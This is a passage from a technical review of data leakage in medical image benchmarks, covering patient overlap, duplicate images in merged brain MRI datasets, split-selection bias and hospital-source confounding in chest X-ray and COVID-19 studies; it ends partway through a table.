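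Shen replied that the official test set had not been available during the study, so it was "more like another hold out set". Shen thought its cases were harder and unlike the training cases, but also asked about the image conversion. Shen's conversion had adjusted the contrast automatically, unlike the one used for the test, so preprocessing may explain some of the drop.

Different preprocessing can't fully explain the gap, because people who trained their own models found one too. Later in the same thread, another user reported 0.83 on validation images and 0.75 on the official test set. This user also found that the radiologists' BI-RADS ratings, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, had almost the same distribution in every part. That is some evidence against the test cases simply being harder.

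Wei, Aviles-Rivero and colleagues (2021) provide the clearest comparison in *Beyond Fine-tuning*. They held out 15% of the official training images, keeping each woman's images in the same split, and tested the same trained models on both the held-out images and the official test set. Their method, MorphHR, changes the first layers of a ResNet-18 so it can take images of twice the height and width.

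| Network | Image size | AUROC, held-out training images | AUROC, official test set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 224 × 288 | 0.782 | 0.726 | 5.6 |
| MorphHR | 448 × 576 | 0.825 | 0.752 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 448 × 576 | 0.838 | 0.788 | 5.0 |
| MorphHR | 896 × 1152 | 0.875 | 0.784 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 896 × 1152 | 0.913 | 0.796 | 11.7 |
| MorphHR | 1792 × 2304 | 0.918 | 0.796 | 12.2 |

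Larger images raised scores by 13.7 points on the held-out images but only 7.1 on the official test set. Replacing the ResNet-18 for 448 × 576 images with its MorphHR version raised scores by 3.7 points on the held-out images but lowered them by 0.5 on the official test set. The held-out images served as the validation set, so any design choices based on them would have raised the scores on them and widened the gap.

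Wei and colleagues say that the official test images were "acquired in a different time". Their only source is the discussion on Shen's code page, where Shen wrote only that the test set was not yet available and did not say when the X-rays were taken. Later work has repeated the explanation, which makes it look better established than it is.

The official split may not separate patients perfectly either. Wei and colleagues count 1,248 women in the official training part and 349 in the test part, 31 more in total than the 1,566 in the collection. The release has separate test lists for masses and calcifications, so a woman with both could be in training on one list and in the test set on the other. Such overlap would normally raise the official score, so it can't explain why that score is low.

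In *Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Two-View Mammography*, Petrini, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) combined the two standard views of each breast. Their AUROC was 0.934 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.848 on the official split. This 8.6-point gap is harder to interpret because they used a larger network for cross-validation and left out benign findings that had not required a callback. They also do not say whether they kept a woman's two breasts in the same fold.

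Their experiments also show that the split can affect which network looks best. Among the single-view versions, EfficientNet-B0 had the lowest AUROC of six networks in cross-validation (0.797) and the highest of five on the official split (0.803). EfficientNet-B4 had the highest in cross-validation (0.876) but only 0.794 on the official split. The five official scores are within about 0.01 of each other, less than the standard error of 0.018, so their order could be chance. Petrini and colleagues appear to have chosen B0 for the official split because of its score on the official test images, which would make their final result slightly too high.

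### Leukaemia cells: C-NMC 2019

C-NMC 2019 is a collection of microscope images of single white blood cells, released for a 2019 challenge on detecting acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The training data contain 10,661 cells from only 73 people, about 146 each. A preliminary test set has 1,867 cells from 28 other people, and the labels of the final test set are not public. Researchers publishing scores after the challenge therefore have to use the preliminary set or their own split.

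*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) collects published results, mostly reported as accuracy or as an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Two studies that used the challenge's own test set reached F1 scores of 0.88 and about 0.90. Later studies that, according to Albzour, split the cells at random reported up to 0.979, though Albzour also lists a random-split study with an accuracy of only 86.2%.

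Albzour measured the effect of overlap by training two classifiers on features from an unchanged pretrained network, using either a random split of the cells or a split with no subject in both the training and test sets. The random split raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.920 for one classifier and from 0.878 to 0.916 for the other. Albzour expects a larger effect when all layers of the network are retrained, but did not test this.

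The same two types of classifier had AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.781 on the organisers' separate preliminary test set, 10 to 14 points lower than in subject-disjoint cross-validation. That drop is more than twice the effect of patient overlap, though chance could account for part of it because the set has only 28 people. When Albzour resampled whole patients, the 95% interval for the best network, an EfficientNet-B0, ran from 0.77 to 0.93.

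That network's average F1 score over three training runs was 0.866, close to the challenge results. A high F1 score is easy to get here because about two thirds of the cells are leukaemic. A program that labelled every cell leukaemic would score 0.79 on the preliminary set, slightly more than the 0.775 of the small vision transformer that Albzour tested.

### Capsule endoscopy: Capsule Vision 2024

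A capsule endoscope is a swallowed camera that films the gut. In the Capsule Vision 2024 challenge, participants sorted single frames into ten classes, such as ulcer, bleeding or normal. The organisers released 37,607 training frames and 16,132 validation frames from a random 70/30 split of four sources. They ranked the entries on a separate official test set of 4,385 images from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) and withheld the test labels until after the evaluation.

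Choi and colleagues audited the release and found that about 72% of the validation frames come from one source, Kvasir-Capsule. All 41 Kvasir-Capsule recordings have frames in both the training and validation sets. For a typical validation frame from this source, the nearest training frame is the next one in the same recording. The number of shared patients is unknown because the release does not identify patients across recordings.

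The team fine-tuned DINOv2, a large pretrained network, and measured a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on the public validation frames. Models trained separately with the same method reached only 28.0% on the official test set, where guessing would give 10%. Their AUROC on that set was 0.72, so they still ranked the images better than chance.

Shared recordings probably contribute to the 54-point gap, but these results can't show by how much. The official test images all come from AIIMS, which supplied only 97 of the 16,132 validation frames, so the network was also tested on largely unfamiliar images.

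Removing the Kvasir-Capsule frames from training, along with five similar frames from other sources, cut the training data by nearly three quarters and lowered balanced accuracy on public validation from 82.5% to 61.2%. Choi and colleagues warn against reading this 21-point drop as the inflation from shared recordings, because the removal also takes away useful examples and changes the number of images in each class. On validation frames from the other three sources, the score rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.9%. On the official test set, it fell from 28.0% to 26.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

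Public validation scores were only a rough guide to the final ranking. Across 24 entries, their rank correlation with official test scores was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Part of the disagreement may have arisen because participants could retrain on both public parts before the final test and may have submitted different models.

### Picking the best of several splits

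Scores also vary between random splits, so a researcher who tries several and reports the best adds a further upward bias, even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets. This is like choosing the luckiest of twenty models, except that the model can stay the same while the test cases change.

In *Classification performance bias between training and test sets in a limited mammography dataset*, Hou, Lo and colleagues (2024) measured how much a random split can change a test score. They used mammograms from 700 women with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, to predict which of them would turn out at surgery to have invasive cancer. They randomly split the women into 400 for training and 300 for testing at least 40 times, keeping the share of invasive cancers constant. The test AUROC of one simple model ranged from 0.59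 to 0.73.

Splits with a high test score tended to have a low cross-validated score on the women in the training set, and vice versa. This makes sense with a fixed pool, because the hard cases missing from an easy test set must be in the training set. The ranking of the models also changed from split to split, and the model that ranked first in the team's earlier study no longer did.

The bias from picking the best draw is easy to estimate. If the scores from different splits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *k* independent splits has an expected score of

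$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k]\approx\mu+c_k\,\sigma,$$

where *c*ₖ grows slowly with *k*. Gündel and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.831 and a standard deviation of 0.019 over several patient-level splits of ChestX-ray14. The table applies the formula to these figures and to Baltruschat and colleagues' results for hernia.

| Splits tried | *c*ₖ | Average of 14 findings (σ = 0.019) | Hernia alone (σ = 0.044) |
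|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.831 | 0.896 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.853 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.860 | 0.964 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.866 | 0.978 |

Reporting only the best of five splits would give a score 2.2 points above the average. Baltruschat and colleagues' best and worst network depths differed by 2.1 points on the official split, so a favorable split could hide a difference of that size or create a false one.

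The 2.2 points may be too high. Gündel and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 0.019. Baltruschat and colleagues' corresponding figure of 0.011 matches the mean of the standard deviations for the 14 findings. That mean overstates how much the average score varies, because a split that raises the score for one finding can lower it for another. If the 14 findings varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.004, and the best of five splits would add about half a point. The hernia column does not have this problem, although its standard deviation comes from just five draws.

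Baltruschat and colleagues also showed that selecting the best result across splits can exaggerate progress. Their network's mean AUROC over five splits beat the best published value for effusion and consolidation. When they took the highest score for each finding instead, the network also beat the published values for pneumonia, edema and hernia.

A reader who sees one split and one random seed cannot tell whether the researchers tried others. Readers may have the same doubt when a team replaces an official test set after scoring low on it, because the team has chosen between two results. Gündel and colleagues avoided this doubt by reporting the official score alongside the higher one and announcing that they would publish their patient lists, so that other groups could test on the same patients.

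## Repeated images and shared patients in merged datasets

The official splits of several popular brain tumour datasets put related images in both the training and test sets, which makes the resulting scores unreliable. The datasets' creators merged older collections that already had images in common, and the merged files no longer show which patient each image came from.

### How three collections became one

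The chain begins with the 3,064 slices from 233 patients described earlier, known as "figshare" after the website that hosts them. Each file contains an image, its tumour type, an outline of the tumour and a patient identifier. The release also includes the five patient-level folds used in the matched comparison in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, so researchers who start from it do not need to make their own.

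Two more collections appeared in 2020 on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share datasets. SARTAJ has 3,264 images in four classes (glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour), and Br35H has images with and without tumours. Neither includes patient identifiers. In 2021, Masoud Nickparvar merged these two collections with the figshare collection into a four-class dataset and released it on Kaggle with its own training and test folders. The merged dataset, now the most widely used of its kind, omits the figshare patient identifiers and folds.

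Datasets often lose documentation in this way. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined how people share 30 highly cited datasets, ten of them medical, on platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. They found vague licences, duplicate copies and missing metadata. A shared copy often keeps only the images and labels needed to train a model. That may be enough for unrelated photographs, but splitting medical images by patient also requires patient identifiers.

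The Nickparvar dataset has also changed over time, so studies give different sizes for it. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, describes version 2, which has 7,200 images, 1,800 in each class. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, used a later release with 16 more no-tumour images, for a total of 7,216. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* gives the size as 7,023, as do other studies, but lists 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, which add up to 7,200. The audit probably used the 7,200-image version, and the 7,023 figure probably comes from an older one.

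Asare tried to trace all 7,216 images by comparing them with the three original collections. The table shows the combined results for the training and test folders.

| Class | figshare | SARTAJ | Br35H | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 580 | 132 | 59 | 1,029 | 1,800 |
| Meningioma | 794 | 259 | 109 | 638 | 1,800 |
| Pituitary tumour | 746 | 217 | 15 | 822 | 1,800 |
| No tumour | 0 | 196 | 1,620 | 0 | 1,816 |

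About a third of the images match none of the declared sources, so Nickparvar may have processed them heavily or taken them from elsewhere. The other attributions are uncertain too. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* reports that 2,670 SARTAJ files have an identical copy in the Nickparvar dataset, yet Asare's method credits only 804 images to SARTAJ. That method assigns each image to the collection with the closest match, so it may credit a shared SARTAJ image to another collection. The newer release may also contain fewer SARTAJ images.

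### Three ways to detect a copy

The simplest search for duplicates uses a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which turns the bytes of a file into a short code. Identical files have the same code, and files that differ in even one byte almost certainly have different codes, so false matches are practically impossible. But the search misses any copy that someone has resized or saved again as a JPEG. Hashing the decoded pixels instead also catches copies that differ only in file format or metadata. With this method, Asare found 626 images in 288 groups of identical copies.

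A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like, so it can match altered copies. Huang and colleagues computed one for each slice in BRISC2025, the collection of 6,000 slices described earlier, which its creators also assembled from several public sources:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
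3. Keep the 64 coarsest patterns and discard the fine detail.
4. Write 1 for each pattern with a value above the median of the 64, and 0 for the others.
5. Compare two images by counting the positions where their 64-bit codes differ.

The team linked two slices if their codes differed in at most six positions and the slices had the same class and viewing direction.

Normalised cross-correlation compares the pixels themselves. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, the researchers shrank each image to 64 × 64 greyscale pixels and calculated

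$$\rho(x,x')=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x'_i-\bar{x}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-\bar{x}')^2}},$$

where *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ are the values of the same pixel in the two images, and x̄ and x̄′ are the average values of each image. The result runs from −1 to 1. Brightening an image or increasing its contrast does not change it. For example, pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a correlation of exactly 1 with pixels of 25, 45, 65 and 85, because the second set is twice the first plus five.

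The researchers called two images near-duplicates if ρ was at least 0.98. They compared every test image with every training image, counted the test images that had a match, and repeated the count at other thresholds. In the Nickparvar dataset, the count fell only from 460 at 0.98 to 432 at 0.995, so it depends little on the exact threshold in that range.

### Why a hash flagged 93% of a clean dataset

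The same researchers also tried a difference hash, a perceptual hash that records whether brightness rises or falls between neighbouring points of a shrunken image. They counted two images as copies if at most five of the 64 bits differed, a common setting. As a control, they used the Kermany chest X-rays, where neither MD5 nor cross-correlation at 0.98 had found any copies across the official split. The difference hash still flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images.

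Two random codes would agree this closely about once in two trillion pairs, but chest X-rays all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, so their codes have most bits in common. Each test image is also compared with 5,216 training images, any of which could be a false match. If one in 2,000 unrelated pairs passed the test, independently of the others, about 93% of test images would have at least one false match (1 − (1 − 1/2000)⁵²¹⁶).

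The difference hash flagged 63% of the Nickparvar test images, but it raised so many false alarms on the chest X-ray control that this figure is not a reliable count of real copies. Cross-correlation separates the two datasets better. The median ρ for a test image's best match is similar in both, at 0.919 for the brain scans and 0.900 for the chest X-rays, but only the brain scans have a second cluster of matches close to 1. The control has no copies, but it may still have patient overlap.

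Huang and colleagues had the same problem with their own hash. It flagged a "near-duplicate" in training for 60% of test slices, even in a collection split strictly by patient. A duplicate rate therefore means little without the rate the same method gives on data known to be clean.

Asare combined the two methods, using a perceptual hash to find candidate pairs and cross-correlation to check them. Of 8,922 candidate pairs, 5,786 passed the check at a threshold of 0.95. Without the check, false matches formed chains, with image A matched to B and B to C, that linked 1,500 training images into a single group. Keeping a group that large on one side of a split left only 180 images for validation.

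None of these methods reliably finds different slices from the same patient. When Huang and colleagues tested their hash on a dataset with patient identifiers, 81.6% of the pairs it matched came from the same patient, but it found only 5.8% of all same-patient pairs. Allowing ten differing bits instead of six raised the share found to 14.0%, but only 39.1% of the matched pairs came from the same patient.

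### Copies and shared patients in the official splits

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* compared each dataset's official test set with its own training set. The table shows the results.

| Dataset | Test images | Identical file in training | Near-duplicate in training (ρ ≥ 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar | 1,600 | 0 | 460 (28.8%) |
| SARTAJ | 394 | 88 (22.3%) | 259 (65.7%) |
| Kermany chest X-rays | 624 | 0 | 0 |

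Anyone who uses the official split of the Nickparvar dataset or SARTAJ inherits these copies, however carefully they train and test their model.

The researchers also recovered some of the missing patient identifiers by using cross-correlation to match Nickparvar images to their figshare originals. This worked for 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice of the same patient in the training folder. In SARTAJ, they could trace only 28 test images, all from patients who also had images in the training set.

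These percentages cover only the traceable images, so they do not show how many patients the rest of the test set shares with training. The matching seems sound, since no image from the no-tumour class matched figshare, which contains only tumours. The researchers warn that figshare stores its images with rows and columns swapped. Anyone who overlooks this will find no matches and may conclude that no patients overlap.

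Asare's audit of the newer release, from November 2026, found higher figures. The two audits and Sharma's count used different criteria and sometimes counted different things.

| What the study counted | Study | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images with a near-duplicate in training | *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* | ρ ≥ 0.98, all pairs | 460 of 1,600 (28.8%) |
| Test images with a near-duplicate in training | Asare | hash match, then ρ ≥ 0.95 | 569 of 1,600 (35.6%) |
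| Traceable test images that share a patient with training | *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* | ρ ≥ 0.98 with a figshare image | 192 of 201 (95.5%) |
| Traceable test images that share a patient with training | Asare | hash match with a figshare image | 296 of 305 (97.0%) |
| Test images with neither a near-duplicate nor a known shared patient | Asare | as above | 773 of 1,600 (48.3%) |
| Images with a near-duplicate anywhere in the dataset | Sharma | hash match within a class | 3,523 of 7,200 (48.9%) |

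The lower correlation threshold probably explains most of the rise from 28.8% to 35.6%. The hash can only have lowered Asare's count, because pairs it missed never reached the correlation check. The newer release may also have contributed, although it has only 16 more training images than the 7,200-image version.

The figures of 48.3% and 48.9% are close only by coincidence. The first is the share of test images that passed every check, and the second is the share of all images that resemble at least one other image in either folder. The second figure includes pairs within the training folder, which do not affect the test score. It also comes from a hash without a correlation check, so some matches may be false. Some of the repetition is deliberate, since Sharma found 203 meningioma files marked as augmented, which are rotated or brightened versions of other images.

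### Predicting a tumour from the file

Merging collections can also link an image's diagnosis to its source. According to Asare's tracing, 391 of the 400 no-tumour test images come from Br35H, while most of the tumour images come from elsewhere. A model could therefore tell whether most images show a tumour by recognising which ones come from Br35H.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* reports that a model using only file properties separated the Nickparvar test images with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959. On the official Kermany test set, file properties had predicted the diagnosis no better than guessing. In the Nickparvar dataset, the rule learned from the training images also works on the official test images because Nickparvar filled both folders from the same sources. On all four classes, the file-only model reached 0.652, where guessing would give 0.25,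 and adding simple measures of overall brightness raised this to 0.830.

The best of nine neural networks scored 0.989 on the same tumour-or-no-tumour question, while ResNet-50 scored 0.967 and ResNet-18 scored 0.965. Scores this high on this test set are therefore weak evidence that a network detects tumours, because the file alone gives almost as much information.

The networks may still have learned to detect tumours. Asare tested which part of the image six fine-tuned networks relied on. Blacking out everything outside the brain lowered their four-class accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 points, while blacking out the brain reduced it to 26% to 40%, so they relied mainly on the brain region. But simple classifiers trained on the background alone reached 84% to 89%, so the area outside the brain also carries a lot of information about the class. Traces of the scanner or of image processing are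 also present within the brain region, where blacking out the background does not remove them.

### Removing copies from the test set or from training

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* trained nine networks on the official Nickparvar training folder and scored each on all 1,600 test images, then on the 1,140 without a near-duplicate in training. Average balanced accuracy was 88.7% on the full test set and 89.6% without the near-duplicates, which at first seems to contradict the expectation that copies on both sides of a split raise the score. Most of the rise came from the three weakest networks, which gained 2.0 to 3.3 points. The other six changed by at most 0.3 points.

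The paper concludes that severe contamination need not inflate a score. But the experiment compared one set of test images with another, and the images in the two sets may not be equally difficult. If *q* is the share of test images with a copy in training, then for ordinary accuracy

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{rest}}=q\,(A_{\text{copied}}-A_{\text{rest}}).$$

Given *q* = 0.2875 and a difference of −0.9 points, the networks were about 3 points less accurate on the copied images than on the rest. This figure is approximate because the paper reports balanced accuracy. This gap does not show how accurate the networks would have been on the copied images without training on the copies.

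Suppose the copied images are hard, and a network would classify 85% of them correctly without training on their copies. Training on the copies raises this to 92%, and the network classifies 95% of the other images correctly. The copies therefore inflate the official score by about 2 points (28.75% of the test set × 7 points). Yet removing the copied images from the test set raises the score from 94.1% to 95%, much like the rise in the experiment.

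To check whether the copied images were harder, the researchers tested two networks that had not trained on any of these datasets. The result was inconclusive, because BiomedCLIP was 3.5 points more accurate on the copied images than on the rest, while CLIP was 10.1 points less accurate. The researchers also estimated how much of a network's output depended on pixels outside the brain. The share was 29.1% for copied images and 28.1% for the others, and they take the small difference as evidence against memorisation. This evidence is weak, because a network could also memorise an image from features of the brain itself.

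A direct measurement of the effect of repeated images has to keep the test images the same and change the training set. Huang and colleagues did this with BRISC2025. After removing identical files, they had 4,955 training images and 995 test images. Using a hash, they linked 1,174 of the training images (23.7%) to at least one test image, directly or through a chain of similar images. They trained one group of models without any of the linked images. For the other group, they swapped about 1,140 unlinked images in each training fold for linked ones of the same class and viewing direction, so both groups had training sets of the same size and class mix.

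The models trained without the linked images averaged 96.5% accuracy over five random seeds. With the linked images in training, accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% interval 2.1 to 3.2), which removed about three quarters of the errors. The gain was between 2.1 and 2.8 points for every seed. The share of meningiomas that the models classified correctly rose by 7.5 points.

Near-duplicates therefore probably inflate scores, though several details of the design affect the size of the gain. The linked images made up about 38% of each contaminated training fold, compared with 23.7% of the training pool, so the gain may differ for someone who uses the official split unchanged. Some of the linked images may be neighbouring slices of one patient rather than copies. They may also come from the same original collections as the test images, which would help a model even without copies. Huang and colleagues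 could not match the two groups by source because BRISC2025 does not record it. They also do not report whether the gain was limited to test images with a linked image in training. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* does report this comparison for an earlier experiment, in which scores fell mainly on test images that had lost a link to training.

Asare removed images from the test set, as in the first experiment, but got the opposite result. Six networks scored 94.5% to 95.6% on the full Nickparvar test set but 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 clean images.

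| | *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* | Asare | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Nickparvar | Nickparvar, newer release | BRISC2025 |
| Removed from | test set | test set | training set |
| Removed images | near-duplicates | near-duplicates and known shared patients | near-duplicates |
| Test images in the two scores | different | different | the same |
| Models in the two scores | the same | the same | trained separately |
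| Metric | balanced accuracy | accuracy | accuracy |
| Score with the linked images | 88.7% | 94.5–95.6% | 99.1% |
| Score without them | 89.6% | 90.3–91.7% | 96.5% |

Asare's drop does not measure leakage any better than the rise did. The networks were right on 98% to 99.7% of the figshare test images but on only 80% to 85% of those from SARTAJ, where the labels are unreliable. Nickparvar notes in the dataset's description that SARTAJ's glioma images were in the wrong categories. Removing known shared patients took out 296 of the 305 figshare images, so the clean subset lost many of the easiest images, and its mix of classes may have changed too. Training on copies and other slices of the same patients may well have helped the networks with the removed images, but the change in sources alone would also have lowered the score.

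Sharma reports a drop from 98.9% with a random split of the Nickparvar images to about 96% with a split that kept similar images together. This is close to Huang and colleagues' result, but the 98.9% figure comes from an early version of the project, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. None of these studies tested networks on the official Nickparvar test set after training them without the copies, so the inflation on that benchmark is still unknown.

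### External tests on images from the training set

A test on a second dataset is not external if the training set already contains that dataset. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* reports that the Nickparvar dataset contains near-duplicates of 2,705 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images (82.9%), most of them identical files. Nickparvar contains near-duplicates of 48.6% of the images in Navoneel, a collection of 253 brain scans that researchers also use for external tests.

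Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of the images it trained on and 85% of new ones. If all the SARTAJ copies were in its training set, its accuracy on SARTAJ would be 0.829 × 99% + 0.171 × 85% ≈ 96.6%. A study could report this as successful external validation, although the model misclassifies about one new image in seven.

Removing the copies leaves 559 SARTAJ images and 130 from Navoneel. On the 559, the nine networks trained on the Nickparvar dataset were on average 3.0 percentage points less accurate than on its official test set. This test is fairer but still poor, because the remaining images may share patients with the training set, which nobody can check without patient identifiers. They may also include many images that Nickparvar left out because they were mislabeled.

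A dataset can overlap with the training data even when its description names a different source. The 5,941 images in BDNeuro-MRI are described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but Asare found that 4,266 of them (71.8%) were near-duplicates of images in the Nickparvar dataset. Images may have been copied from either dataset into the other, or both may include images from the same unnamed source.

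Filtering out these copies changed the comparison between models. On the official Nickparvar test set, the accuracies of Asare's six networks were within about one percentage point of each other, and none of the 15 pairwise differences was statistically significant. On the 1,675 remaining BDNeuro-MRI images, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%, and 12 of the 15 differences were significant. MedSigLIP-448, which had the best validation score, had the lowest accuracy on these images. If all six networks had scored 99% on the copies, their accuracy on the unfiltered dataset would have ranged only from about 93% to 98%.

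The problem extends beyond brain tumours. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched about 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans. There are more pairs than scans because a scan that appears in four datasets forms six pairs. These counts are minimums because perceptual hashes miss some copies.

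Scans can also reach a dataset by several routes. The liver scans in LiTS are also distributed under another name in a larger collection. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG both include LiTS scans, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of these datasets. A researcher who trains on AbdomenAtlas and tests on LiTS may not realise that the two overlap. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn that as merged collections include more public datasets, fewer remain for independent testing. They have published their hashes so that other researchers can check a dataset for known overlaps before using it.

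## Datasets in which the source of an image predicts its diagnosis

A merged dataset can give misleading scores even if it contains no copies and the split keeps each patient's images together. One cause is source confounding, a link between an image's source and its label. Such a link is probably why file properties predicted the diagnosis in the Nickparvar dataset.

### Two hospitals in numbers

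Suppose a dataset contains one image from each of 2,000 patients, 1,000 at hospital A and 1,000 at hospital B. At A, 950 of the patients have the disease, and at B, 50 do. A model that labels every image from A "diseased" and every image from B "healthy" is right for 1,900 of the 2,000 patients, or 95%. It would be useless to a doctor at either hospital, because it gives every patient there the same diagnosis.

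A random patient-level split does not expose the problem, because both hospitals still appear in the training and test sets. If 20% of the patients go to the test set, it will hold about 190 diseased and 10 healthy patients from A, and 10 diseased and 190 healthy patients from B. The same rule is right for 380 of these 400, so its accuracy is still 95%. Stratification and cross-validation don't help either, because each part still has the same mix of hospitals. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* found the same overlap in a current benchmark, WSI-VQA, which is a collection of questions about pathology slides. Its training and test sets share no patients, but every hospital in the test set also supplied training slides.

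For two sources, a model that knows only the source has an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{A}\mid\text{diseased})+P(\text{B}\mid\text{healthy})\right],$$

where A is the source with more disease. In the example this is 0.95, although the AUROC within each hospital is 0.5.

### Recognising the hospital from a chest X-ray

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and split both by patient. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

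A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right were strongly predictive, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

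A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the joint test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. The joint score can exceed both single-hospital scores because most of these pairs contain one image from each hospital. The shares below are estimates from the test-set sizes and the results that Zech and colleagues report.

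| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | not reported |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | not reported |

To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked at least about 98% of the pairs in the top row correctly, even if it made no mistakes in the bottom row. It did far worse when both X-rays came from the same hospital, so most of its advantage across hospitals probably came from recognising where an image was taken.

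The network's AUROC was 0.815 on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data. This was 0.116 below the joint score, but above the 0.725 and 0.756 that networks trained only on NIH or only on Mount Sinai data achieved on the same X-rays. Pooling the hospitals inflated the estimate of performance without clearly making the network worse. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores on them are imprecise.

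An image's source can predict its diagnosis even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a neural network classified portable X-rays as coming from the wards or the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### COVID-19 images from merged collections

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers combined positive X-rays from new collections with negative ones from older collections. One source could then supply all the positive images and another all the negative ones. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that reported accuracies above 90% and lists 20 that used the Kermany X-rays of children as controls or as examples of other diseases. A model trained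 on such data could learn to tell adults from children.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether models could classify X-rays without the lungs. They blacked out the centre of each image, removing most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on the rest. The results were similar to those with whole images.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured how far such models' scores fall on other data. They built two datasets, each with its COVID-19 cases from one source and its controls mostly or entirely from another:

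- Dataset I combined ChestX-ray14 with 408 images from GitHub-COVID, a collection drawn from scientific publications and websites. Of the 408, 312 showed patients with COVID-19.
- Dataset II combined 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same region.

The team kept each patient's images together in one part of the split, trained a DenseNet-121 on one dataset, and tested it on both. They repeated this with five random splits.

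| Training data | AUROC on the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The network trained on Dataset I lost about half of its advantage over chance when tested on the other dataset. Drawing both classes from one region did not prevent the drop.

Different definitions of a positive case could also have lowered the external scores. Published images are likely to show visible signs of COVID-19, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencian images, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of the disease. The external AUROC of the networks trained on Dataset II rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, so the difference in definitions explains little of the gap.

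The team also edited images to see what changed a network's output. In one example, they replaced the left-right marker on a COVID-19-negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) used two X-ray datasets in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. BIMCV contains positives and negatives from 11 medical centres in the Valencian region, while COVIDx takes all its negatives from one collection and its positives from five others. To reverse the link between source and diagnosis, they made two more datasets by pairing the positives of each with the negatives of the other. The table gives the range across four networks.

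| Source of positives / negatives in training | Source of positives / negatives in test | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV / BIMCV | BIMCV / BIMCV | 0.59–0.71 | 0.65–0.76 |
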